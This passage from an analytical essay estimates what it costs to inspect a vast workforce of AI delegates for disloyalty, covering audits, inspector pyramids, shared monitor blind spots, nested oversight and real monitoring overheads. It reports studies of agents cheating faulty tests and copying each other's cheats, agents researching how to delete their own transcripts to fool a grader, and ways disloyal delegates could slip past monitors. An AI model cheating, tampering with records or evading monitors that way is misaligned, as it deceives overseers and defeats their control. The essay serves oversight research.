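The model overstates how well the regime would work because it assumes that audits never fail, and the paper leaves unreliable audits to future work. If audits caught only 50 percent of the false claims they examined, the audit rates in the example would have to double to 50 and 80 percent. If they caught less than 40 percent, no audit rate would deter false claims to the highest level. Not auditing the lowest level is also safe only if a delegate with little access can do little harm, which is another reason to keep a minimum rate of random audits.

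### What would tracing contacts add?

Finding one cheating agent can also help inspectors decide where to look next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how cheating spreads among AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were to report a task it couldn't complete and not to write code just to pass the test. In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Vaid had one agent in each network cheat from the start.

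The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after that to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Part of that gap could arise because more tempting problems produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours. But when Vaid controlled what agents saw, exposure to a cheat still had a very large effect.

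Suppose an inspector in the regime catches a delegate cheating, and the delegate has six contacts whose work it shares. If Vaid's rate applied, close readings of all six would take about 90 delegate-days and expose two or three more cheats. If one delegate in 10,000 were cheating, random sampling would take about 26,000 inspections to find that many. Even following up a million cheats this way would require at most six million close readings, an inspection share of 0.0025 percent.

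The advantage of tracing shrinks as misconduct spreads. Once 30 percent of a network is cheating, a random inspection finds a cheater nearly a third of the time, and knowing a cheater's neighbours adds little. Tracing also works only if delegates have few contacts. If a million of them read the same shared memory, they all count as neighbours, and tracing doesn't narrow the search among them.

Catching a cheat doesn't stop others from copying it. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's records cheated too. Inspectors would probably have to remove rejected cheats from the records, although Vaid did not test this. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30. A warning takes a few dozen tokens,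 so it costs far less than any inspection.

Resetting the delegates that tracing finds may be enough to correct them. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on their next problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39 percent compared with 32.

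Susceptibility varied greatly between models. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A regime could test each version's susceptibility during its deep audit, before any copies saw a bad example.

Copying a shortcut is very different from treason, however. Copies of a disloyal version can behave alike without any contact, so after catching one traitor the centre should also sample delegates that share its weights, memory files or original model. If 1 percent of that version were disloyal, a sample of 459 copies would have a 99 percent chance of including a traitor, and reading them closely would take about 19 delegate-years. A delegate that turned because of something only it had experienced would not share its disloyalty with other copies, and if it also worked alone, tracing would never lead to it.

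## Do layers of inspectors keep the bill down?

The inspectors would be AI systems too, and a careless or disloyal one could pass every delegate it examined. The centre therefore needs a second layer of inspectors to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on. Each layer can be much smaller than the one below it, so there are only a few layers to pay for.

Suppose each inspector covers 100 subordinates and uses as much computation as one of them. Ten billion delegates then need 100 million inspectors. Checking those inspectors takes another million, and the layers above contain 10,000, 100 and one. The five layers contain about 101 million inspectors, so inspection uses 1.01 percent as much computation as the delegates do. No inspector checks the one at the top, so the centre has to trust it on other grounds.

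Economists call the number of subordinates per superior the span of control. With a span of s, the layers together cost

1/s + 1/s² + 1/s³ + … = 1/(s − 1)

of the computation that the delegates use. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, use the same arithmetic for companies, where n workers need about (n − 1)/(s − 1) managers. They also cite Martin Beckmann, who found in 1960 that administrative costs grow roughly in proportion to the firm, and concluded that these costs can't limit its size. Likewise, if the regime grew to ten trillion delegates, it would need two more layers, but the share would still be about 1 percent.

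### What a hundredth of an inspector buys

An inspector with 100 subordinates can spend at most a hundredth of its computation on each. Giving each inspector more subordinates lowers the cost by making every inspection shallower.

| Span | Layers | Inspection share | Most inspection per delegate each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 33% | 91 delegate-days |
| 10 | 10 | 11% | 37 delegate-days |
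| 100 | 5 | 1% | 3.7 delegate-days |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.001% | 5 delegate-minutes |

According to Goubko and Mishin, a manager in most human organisations directly oversees between 4 and 10 people. An inspector overseeing 100 delegates, and reading at METR's rate, could read one day of each delegate's work about once every four years. A deep audit of a single delegate would take all of the inspector's computation for a thousand years.

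The pyramid doesn't reduce the computation needed to inspect delegates. Its bottom layer uses 1 percent of the delegates' computation, and the centre would need just as much to do the same inspections without a pyramid. The four layers above it, which inspect the inspectors, add only 0.01 percentage points.

The layers would cost more if each needed more capable inspectors than the one below. If every inspector is m times as large as its subordinates, the share becomes m/(s − m). With a span of 100 and an m of 10, that is 11 percent, and the top inspector would be 100,000 times as large as a delegate.

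### What reaches the top?

Each layer also has to report accurately to the layer above. If each does so with a probability of 0.95, a report has a 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, chance of passing through five layers intact. If the centre responds with an order sent back down through the same layers, with the same odds at each, the report and the order both arrive intact only 60 percent of the time.

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used losses of this kind to explain why companies don't grow forever. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. His evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one case, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing of an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson argued that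 control would decline in this way even if every subordinate wanted what the superior wanted, and faster if they didn't.

Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, sets out the simplest version of the model. A firm with k layers of managers has sᵏ workers. If each layer preserves a fraction a of the control, the workers' useful output is

(a·s)ᵏ

Another layer multiplies the number of workers by s and the wage bill by about s, but output by only a·s. Revenue per worker falls with every layer while the cost per worker hardly changes, so at some size the firm should stop growing.

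Suppose a delegate that does exactly what the centre wants produces work worth 30 percent more than the computation it uses. With a span of 100 and 95 percent control per layer, five layers reduce the value of its work to 1.006 times its computation. The delegate and its share of the inspectors cost 1.01 times its computation, so the regime would make a small loss. It would do best with four layers, which would limit it to 100 million delegates.

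An AI regime can avoid much of the loss that occurs as orders pass down through the layers, because computers copy text exactly. The centre could send the same order to all ten billion delegates without any inspector rewording it, although the delegates might still interpret it differently.

Reports going up are harder to preserve. No inspector can read everything its hundred subordinates have read, so each layer has to leave something out. Suppose a hundred delegates scattered at random across the workforce are plotting together. Almost certainly no two share an inspector, and any two have only a 1 percent chance of sharing a superior below the very top. Each of their inspectors might see one slightly odd delegate, but only an inspector that received all the oddities could see the pattern. If every layer dropped minor oddities from its summary, nobody would see the plot.

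Narrower spans might help. In an extended version of his model, Williamson assumed that control weakens as a superior divides attention among more subordinates. His formula is a = exp(−c·s²), where a is the fraction of control preserved per layer and s is the span. If c is set so that a span of 100 preserves 95 percent of control per layer, the regime's choices are as follows.

| Span | Layers | Inspection share | Control left at the bottom |
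|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11% | 99.5% |
| 46 | 6 | 2.2% | 94% |
| 100 | 5 | 1% | 77% |
| 316 | 4 | 0.3% | 13% |

On these assumptions, raising the inspection share from 1 percent to 2.2 percent would remove most of the control loss. But in the formula, control falls very quickly as the span widens, and Mookherjee notes that one of Williamson's results seems to depend on this. Nobody has measured how control changes with span for AI inspectors.

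Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, are more pessimistic. They add time to the model and conjecture, from a simulation, that control in every hierarchy eventually falls so low that superiors lack the information to work out what is wrong, even if nothing outside the organisation changes. Their argument depends on people garbling what they hear and remember. A regime could probably slow the loss of control by restarting its inspectors from a tested state and keeping the original records, but a restarted inspector would still have to rely on other inspectors' summaries.

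### Does it matter when the inspectors look?

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replied to Williamson that whether loss of control limits a firm's size depends on how supervision works. Their supervisors are employees who would rather not work, and so need supervisors themselves. Loss of control may limit the firm's size if employees can tell when someone is checking on them, but it sets no limit if they can't.

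Suppose each inspector has a hundred subordinates and divides its working time equally among them, and everybody works only while being watched. The top inspector works all the time, so each of the hundred below it is watched, and therefore works, 1 percent of the time. Each of their subordinates is then watched only 0.01 percent of the time. Five levels down, each delegate is watched one ten-billionth of the time, which is as much attention as the top inspector could have given it without the pyramid.

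If the checks come at unpredictable times and the penalty is large enough, an inspector has to work all the time to be sure of avoiding it. It then gives its full attention to the layer below, whose members have the same reason to work. Inspection therefore doesn't weaken from one layer to the next, however many layers are added.

Economists haven't settled the matter. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that the claim holds only with "brave additional assumptions", and cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. The two theories also concern different failures, since surprise checks can make a lazy inspector work but can't give a diligent one time to read more. Mookherjee points out that Calvo and Wellisz assume supervisors report their findings honestly. Later models, starting with Jean Tirole's in 1986, allow supervisors to collude with the people they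 supervise. If inspectors and their subordinates wanted the same ruler overthrown, they wouldn't need bribes to collude.

### Inspectors with the same blind spots

The calculations so far treat each layer's errors as independent, but inspectors can fail together, as repeated audits of one version do. Suppose five inspectors examine the same disloyal delegate. Each has a 90 percent chance of detecting it, and half of each one's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. The delegate then gets past all five about 5 percent of the time, compared with once in 100,000 times if their errors were independent.

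Inspectors and delegates built from one original model are likely to have such blind spots, for the same reason that copies share faults. Using models from different companies might help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

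Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, as did models with the same architecture. But more accurate models also agreed on more errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, using inspectors from a rival developer gives less protection as models improve.

This result comes from exam questions, and researchers would have to test whether it carries over to judging loyalty. Some of the agreement probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. But a well-disguised delegate would put its inspectors in much the same position, because the tempting wrong answer would be that it is loyal.

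Kim and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers. Each judge gave inflated marks to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The inflation was often worst for models from the judge's own company. An upper inspector in a pyramid can make the same mistake when it re-examines a lower one's verdict. It may notice that the lower inspector skipped the work, but it will confirm a careful but wrong verdict if both inspectors are prone to the same error.

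Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each model-judge pair against known answers. The centre could plant delegates with known disloyalties, record which inspectors fail on the same ones, and assign inspectors with different weaknesses to successive layers. This would work only for disloyalties that somebody had thought to plant.

### Can a weak inspector vouch for a stronger one?

If the centre has trustworthy AI systems that are less capable than the delegates it wants to use, it could have one of them check a slightly more capable system, which would then be trusted to check an even more capable one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

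They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system chess uses, in which a player rated 400 points above another is ten times as likely to win as to lose. Suppose the task gives inspectors a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents, and the centre's best trusted system is 800 points less able than the delegates it wants to deploy. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the task on both sides, the number of steps has the following effect.

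| Steps | Chance of success at each | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Adding steps makes each one easier but gives the chain more places to fail. Here four steps are best, and the chain still fails two times in three. When the task favours the system under inspection, Engels and colleagues find that a single step is usually best.

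To get realistic numbers, they had language models play four games against each other. In one, a model hid a flaw in a computer program and another had to spot it. In another, a model played an AI trying to escape from a company while its opponent tried to stop it. The third was Mafia, a party game in which players look for a hidden killer among them, and in the fourth the inspector judged a debate. They used the results to estimate how often the best chain of steps would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first inspector. The estimates were 9.4 percent for the escape game, 10 percent for the hidden flaw, 13.5 percent for Mafia and 51.7 percent for the debate, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

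These numbers come from early 2025 models acting out roles. The researchers tested only single steps and used those results to calculate the results for chains. They warn that dependence between real steps could make the errors compound or shrink. Even so, the estimates are far below what a regime would want before giving its delegates weapons.

The regime would also have to repeat the climb whenever it introduced more capable delegates. Engels and colleagues describe how the risk builds up if any failure is permanent. With one climb a year and a 1 percent chance of failure each time, the chance that the centre is still in control falls to half after 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the shortest span that *AGI and Lock-in* considers, the regime would have to keep the yearly risk below one in 1.4 million or stop upgrading its delegates.

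### Who is responsible for the whole?

Reliable inspectors can still miss a problem if each assumes that catching it is another's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep average costs below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

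Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two least capable. But more capable models didn't have larger gaps on every task. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

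The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for bystanders leaving it to each other to act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they found that it would let patients die, they were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as someone else's responsibility. Whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84 percent of the difference between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker on the news task.

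Srinivasan and colleagues found that extra layers of review didn't reliably help. They tried giving every programmer its own reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

The manager wrote a document setting out what safety required and put one agent in charge of the finished program's safety, with authority to change any file. Together, these two changes raised the share of sepsis cases caught across the five models by about 32 points over an ordinary team, to slightly above a single agent's share. In a separate test with teams writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

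All the models came from Anthropic and none of the agents was working against its team, so the experiment offers little evidence about catching disloyal agents. It does suggest a weakness in the pyramid, because an inspector that checks its hundred subordinates one by one may approve each of them while their combined work does harm. The regime could assign some inspectors to whole operations instead of individual delegates. At the experiment's ratio of one lead to eight other agents, full-time leads would add about 12 percent to the inspection share. At one lead per thousand delegates they would add 0.1 percent, but nobody has tested whether one lead can cover so many. A lead that can change any file also holds a dangerous post and needs close inspection itself.

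### Re-checking a fifth of the audits

The best evidence that inspecting inspectors works comes from another experiment in Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the going price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it.

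For two years, the researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor by lot.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

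False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

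The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much the re-checks achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, an auditor the factory can dismiss has a reason to be lenient, even if someone occasionally repeats its readings.

A regime could copy most of this cheaply. It could assign inspectors by lot, and no delegate would have any say in what happened to its inspector. Re-checking would cost more than in the basic pyramid, where the second layer has only enough computation to repeat 1 percent of the first layer's inspections. If every layer repeated 20 percent of the work of the layer below, and the first layer cost 1 percent, the total would be

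1% × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …) = 1.25%

The extra quarter of a percentage point also makes deterrence easier. If a re-check always exposes a false report, then by Becker's condition a 20 percent chance of a re-check deters an inspector whose penalty is only four times its gain from lying.

But pollution is much easier to re-check than an AI's loyalty. A second engineer with a working instrument gets close to the true reading, whereas a second inspector of an AI may have the same blind spot as the first. Rewarding inspectors for agreeing with the re-check, as Gujarat did in the second year, would then reward shared mistakes. The regime could instead base the reward on planted cases where it already knows the answer.

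## Would the total stay a small share of the regime's computation?

On favourable assumptions, all the regime's inspections together would add about 2 percent to the computation its delegates use for their work. The inspection share is

S = (V·A/W + a + f·c + r·m) × (1 + h)

Here V is the number of versions that need a deep audit each year, A is the computation one audit takes, and W is the delegates' yearly work. Probes add a share a. A second inspector re-reads a fraction f of the work, using c times the computation the work originally took. The centre re-examines a random fraction r of its delegates each year, using m times the computation each one uses. Checking the inspectors takes extra computation h.

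| Part of the bill | Assumption | Inspection share |
|---|---|---|
| Deep audits | 1,000 versions at 1,000 delegate-years each | 0.01% |
| Probes | On all work | 0.1% |
| Second readings | An equal-sized inspector re-reads 1% of the work | 1% |
| Random re-examinations | 0.1% of delegates, at ten times their own computation | 1% |
| Checks on the inspectors | 1% of everything above | 0.02% |
| Total | | 2.13% |

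A more careful regime would add four checks. Hashing every copy's weights daily takes 0.07 percent of the computation, and recomputing 1 percent of all output takes up to 0.33 percent. Closely reading everything done in the million most dangerous posts takes 0.15 percent, and deeply auditing the 100,000 most dangerous delegates every year takes 1 percent. These checks bring the total to about 3.7 percent.

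This amount of computation gives limited protection. The random re-examinations cover ten million delegates a year, and ten delegate-years of computation is enough to read about eight months of one delegate's work at METR's rate. If those readings detect 90 percent of the disloyal delegates examined, the centre has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one when about 5,100 are disloyal. If only ten were disloyal, it would probably find none of them.

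### What does monitoring cost in practice?

The best real figure for monitoring AI agents at work comes from OpenAI, which built a new monitoring system for its most capable models after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computation this monitoring needs at roughly 20 percent of the computation used to run the monitored models. Detectors check a model's activations at every token it writes and pass anything worrying to a series of AI investigators, each using more computation than the last. The investigators read the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat the safeguards.

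That is about 20 times the overhead of the filter Anthropic uses against requests for help with weapons, which adds about 1 percent. Anthropic's filter can often recognise a dangerous request from a single exchange, but OpenAI's investigators may have to follow an agent through many steps that each look harmless.

OpenAI's task is closer to the regime's. If screening took 20 percent of the regime's computation instead of 1.1 percent, the total would rise to about 21 percent. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the work its investigators read. An inspector the same size as the model it checks would reach 20 percent by re-reading a fifth of the work, while close readings at METR's rate would reach 20 percent by covering 1.3 percent of it.

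The figure also covers only the work OpenAI monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company has not disclosed what share of its total computation that work makes up. The overhead across the whole company could be much lower than 20 percent.

If the regime has a fixed stock of chips, inspection leaves less computation for the delegates' work. At an inspection share of S, the delegates can do 1/(1 + S) of the work they could do without inspection.

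| Inspection regime | Inspection share | Work left on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable case | 2.1% | 98% |
| Screening at OpenAI's rate | 21% | 83% |
| An equal-sized watcher for every delegate | 100% | 50% |
| A close reading of all work | 1,500% | 6% |
| A yearly deep audit of ten billion unique delegates | 100,000% | 0.1% |

### Which assumption matters most?

The next table starts from the favourable case and changes one assumption at a time. The new values come from earlier sections, from the methods that need more computation and the less favourable conditions.

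| Assumption | Favourable value | Costlier value | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a deep audit, in delegate-years | 1,000 | 32,000 | 2.4% |
| Re-checks of inspectors | 1% | 25% | 2.6% |
| Work passed to the second inspector | 1% | 5% | 6.2% |
| First-stage monitor | Probe | Retrained layer | 6.3% |
| Delegates re-examined at random each year | 0.1% | 1% | 11% |
| Second inspector | Equal-sized | Close reading | 16% |
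| Delegates that need their own deep audit | None | 1 in 1,000 | 103% |
| | | All | about 100,000% |

The total depends far more on how many delegates need their own audit than on anything else. Most other changes keep the total tolerable, and the regime could reverse several of them by accepting a higher risk of missing something. Once 210,000 delegates need separate audits, or about one in 48,000, deep audits use as much computation as all other inspections combined.

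A regime with ten billion unique delegates could still limit audits to 1 percent of its computation, but that would allow only 100,000 audits a year. Even if the audits never missed a disloyal delegate, they would have a 99 percent chance of finding one only if about 460,000 delegates were disloyal. The regime could audit every delegate with the same computation only if each audit took no more than 3.65 delegate-days. At METR's rate, that is enough to read about six hours of a delegate's work.

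The centre might use less computation by auditing only what has changed since a delegate was last identical to its version. Suppose such an audit took one delegate-year instead of 1,000. Auditing one delegate in a hundred this way would then take 1 percent of the computation needed to run all the delegates for a year, and auditing every delegate would take 100 percent. But a small change can alter how a delegate uses everything it already knew, so an auditor who studied only the change could miss its effect. Nobody has shown how much of a full audit this shortcut could safely replace.

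### Why don't cheaper chips lower the share?

Cheaper chips cut the cost of work and inspection equally, so the share stays the same. In practice, AI developers have also used cheaper computation to do more. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that over seven years, AI models grew about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Together, these increases imply about 400 million times as much computation per task, before accounting for the large efficiency gains he also notes.

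The number of tasks is growing too. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures how much OpenAI's own researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay. A year of monthly doubling would multiply that use about 4,000 times. The extra text would need probes, second readings and random checks.

As the work grows, only the audits of shared versions become a smaller share of it. If the regime expanded to a trillion delegates but still ran 1,000 versions, deep audits would fall from 0.01 percent of the work to 0.0001 percent. This would hardly change the total, because deep audits are already the smallest item in the favourable case.

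The share falls when inspection gains efficiency faster than the work it inspects. The overhead of Anthropic's filters fell this way, from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent. Monitoring of delegates might improve similarly, but some of the gain could be lost if delegates get better at hiding.

A regime could also decide that its delegates already do enough work. If computation became 100 times cheaper and the delegates did no more than before, giving each one a watcher of equal size would cost as much as a 1 percent inspection share had cost earlier. The regime could easily afford this, even though the inspection share would be 100 percent. This option is open mainly to a regime without serious rivals, since others would have to keep up with competitors that spent their savings on more work.

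### Can a regime afford one watcher per person?

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution would have the resources to have a loyal AI watch every human constantly, though stability would require far less. In 2022, $10 an hour rented eight graphics chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more. The price of computation had historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, and AGI could speed up that fall and make the world much richer. The essay therefore predicts that AI systems will far outnumber humans, so watching everybody would take a small fraction of productive capacity.

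The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a lot of growth. At $10 an hour, one watcher costs about $88,000 a year, and watchers for eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times world output. If prices fell at historical rates for a decade, the bill would be between $2.3 trillion, about 2 percent of current world output, and $117 trillion, roughly all of it.

The share also depends on the number of AI systems. Eight billion watchers would amount to 80 percent of the illustrative regime's ten billion delegates, but only 0.8 percent if it had a trillion delegates.

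This saving disappears when delegates have to watch each other. Every additional delegate needs another watcher, so the share is 100 percent whether there are ten billion delegates or ten trillion. A watcher that read but wrote almost nothing might use 20 to 33 percent as much computation as the work itself, since reading is three to five times as fast as writing. That is still more than nine times the share in the favourable case, and it does not fall as the workforce grows.

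The argument also assumes that the watchers are loyal. That is reasonable when the aim is to show that humans and other outsiders could not overthrow an institution that already has loyal AI systems, but it can't show that an institution has the resources to find out whether those systems are loyal. The essay also acknowledges that a loyal AI may not understand what a more capable disloyal one is doing, and suggests that the institution might have to prohibit any AI better than its own.

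### What else does inspection cost?

Some of the largest costs may not appear in the computing bill. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and put its largest planned training run on hold. A regime that stopped all its delegates for two weeks a year would lose 3.8 percent of their work, which is more than the total inspection bill in the favourable case.

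OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. In those 60 minutes, a delegate writing 50 tokens a second would produce 180,000 tokens, enough to carry out a short attack. Pausing the delegate at the first sign of trouble would be safer, but every false alarm would then interrupt its work and that of any delegates waiting for its results.

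Some monitors cause less delay than others. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a probe can score a model's output while the model is writing it, whereas a separate classifier needs at least one extra step. When the monitor checks incoming prompts, a small separate model can run alongside the main one. Adding a question about harm to the prompt, or running a retrained layer, can delay the response. A two-stage system delays only the cases that the first stage passes to the second.

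If the second inspector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the work it re-read, the regime would face about 100,000 false alarms a day, counting each delegate's day as one case. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 6,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Any state could hire that many, but it would also have to worry about their loyalty.

Following up the random re-examinations could take much more computation. Suppose 5 percent of the loyal delegates re-examined fail, or 500,000 a year. A deep audit of each would add 5 percentage points to the inspection share, more than tripling it. To keep these audits to 0.1 percent of the regime's computation, the centre would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent or less, or it could reset most of the suspects without an audit.

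Under the earlier schedule of daily sampling, a loyal delegate would be reset about once every five and a half years, losing its experience. A clerk that takes a month to regain full speed, improving steadily, would lose about 0.8 percent of its work to these resets, and an envoy that needs three years would lose about a quarter. The far smaller random sample in the favourable case would cause almost no resets.

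Wrongly blocked tasks are a further loss. Anthropic's first filter raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. If the regime lost a similar share of its delegates' work, the loss would be nearly four times the computation its probes use. At the 0.05 percent that Cunningham and colleagues report for the newer filter, the loss would be half the computation the probes use.

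The regime also has to keep records for its inspectors. At about four bytes per token, a delegate writes about 6 gigabytes of text a year, so the text of all ten billion would fill about three million 20-terabyte hard drives. Their activations would fill 300 billion drives. It therefore makes sense to store the text and each version's weights, then recompute the activations of any passage an inspector wants to study.

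Such an archive would need protection from the delegates themselves. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident extensively researched how to edit and delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed an automated grader would check how they had solved their tasks.

Finally, the regime might have to choose less capable delegates because inspectors understand them better. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an institution that relies on a less effective kind of AI because its goals are more stable, and has to stop anyone else from developing a better one. If the delegates that inspectors understand better did 10 percent less work with the same computation, the loss would be equivalent to almost five times the computation used for inspection in the favourable case.

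### How much inspection is worth buying?

A regime can give its delegates narrower powers instead of trying to learn more about them. Bergemann and colleagues analyse this choice with a simple model. Suppose a delegate learns how much money a province needs, a number between 0 and 1 that the centre cannot see. The centre wants the budget to equal the need, but the delegate wants to add an amount b, its bias. The centre's loss is the square of the difference between the budget and the need. The centre can limit this loss by capping the budget, though a low cap will leave some provinces with less than they need.

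The centre doesn't know each delegate's bias. It knows only the average bias b̄ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the biases vary. As long as no delegate's bias exceeds the cap, the best cap is

1 − √(b̄² + σ²)

The paper describes a smaller σ as greater interpretability, since the designer can then predict the bias more accurately. Reducing σ² loosens the cap exactly as much as reducing b̄² by the same amount.

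They differ in value. In the table, half the delegates have a bias 0.1 above the average and half 0.1 below it. The last two columns show what happens if every delegate has the average bias instead.

| Average bias | Best cap with mixed biases | Loss with mixed biases | Loss with equal biases | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.0154 | 0.0087 | −44% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.0549 | 0.0540 | −2% |
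| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.0726 | 0.0747 | +3% |

The centre gives nearly loyal delegates a lot of freedom and gains a great deal from knowing how they will use it. When delegates are badly biased, a tight cap already restrains the worst half while the better half still does useful work, so making them all alike removes more good behaviour than bad. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that alignment and interpretability are complements, meaning that progress on either makes progress on the other more valuable.

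But training delegates to be more alike is different from inspecting them to find out which half each belongs to. If inspectors could sort the two halves without changing them, the centre could set a separate cap for each, which would always help. It would reduce the loss by about 5 percent in all three rows of the table.

That may not be enough to justify the inspections. Suppose biased decisions cost the regime 10 percent of the value of its delegates' work. Reducing this loss by 5 percent would save 0.5 percent of that value, while even the favourable inspection scheme costs about 2 percent. The centre might do better against ordinary favouritism or waste by tightening its delegates' permissions and inspecting less.

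A coup is different because the loss would be far larger than any in the model. Suppose the regime cares equally about its output in each of the next 100 years and would lose all of it in a coup. Giving up 2 percent of output every year is then worthwhile if it reduces the yearly risk of a coup by at least 0.02 percentage points. A watcher for every delegate, which halves output, would have to reduce that risk by at least 0.5 percentage points to be worthwhile.

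For a regime that plans a million years ahead, the watchers are worth having if they reduce the yearly risk by one in two million. Such a regime might devote an enormous share of its computation to inspection even if a small share provided nearly as much security. The favourable estimate is for the computation needed for a modest amount of inspection, so it is a poor guide to how much the regime would use.

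### How much do human societies spend on guarding?

The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev have estimated how many people do guard labour, the work of guarding and controlling others. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, define it as occupations devoted to getting work out of other workers. By their estimate, it rose from 19.5 percent of the American labour force in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017.

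Dividing these figures by the rest of the labour force makes them comparable with an inspection share, and gives 24 percent for 1950 and 42 percent for 2017. The favourable inspection regime's share would be about a twentieth of the 2017 figure, and even screening at OpenAI's rate would come to only half of it. An equal-sized watcher for every delegate would come to more than twice the 2017 figure.

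The comparison is rough. A supervisor who counts as guard labour may spend most of the day planning work or training people, while an AI inspector would only inspect. Broader definitions of guard labour can also include police and soldiers, who protect against outsiders. A regime of AI delegates would need similar protection, and the inspection share doesn't include it.

Still, the American economy works with a share of guard labour that would be high as a share of the regime's computation, so a share well above 2 percent need not make the regime unworkable. In a 2014 article summarised by the Santa Fe Institute, Bowles and Jayadev reported that guard labour's share of the American labour force had risen fivefold since 1890, even as the country became much richer. They also found more guard labour in places with more inequality.
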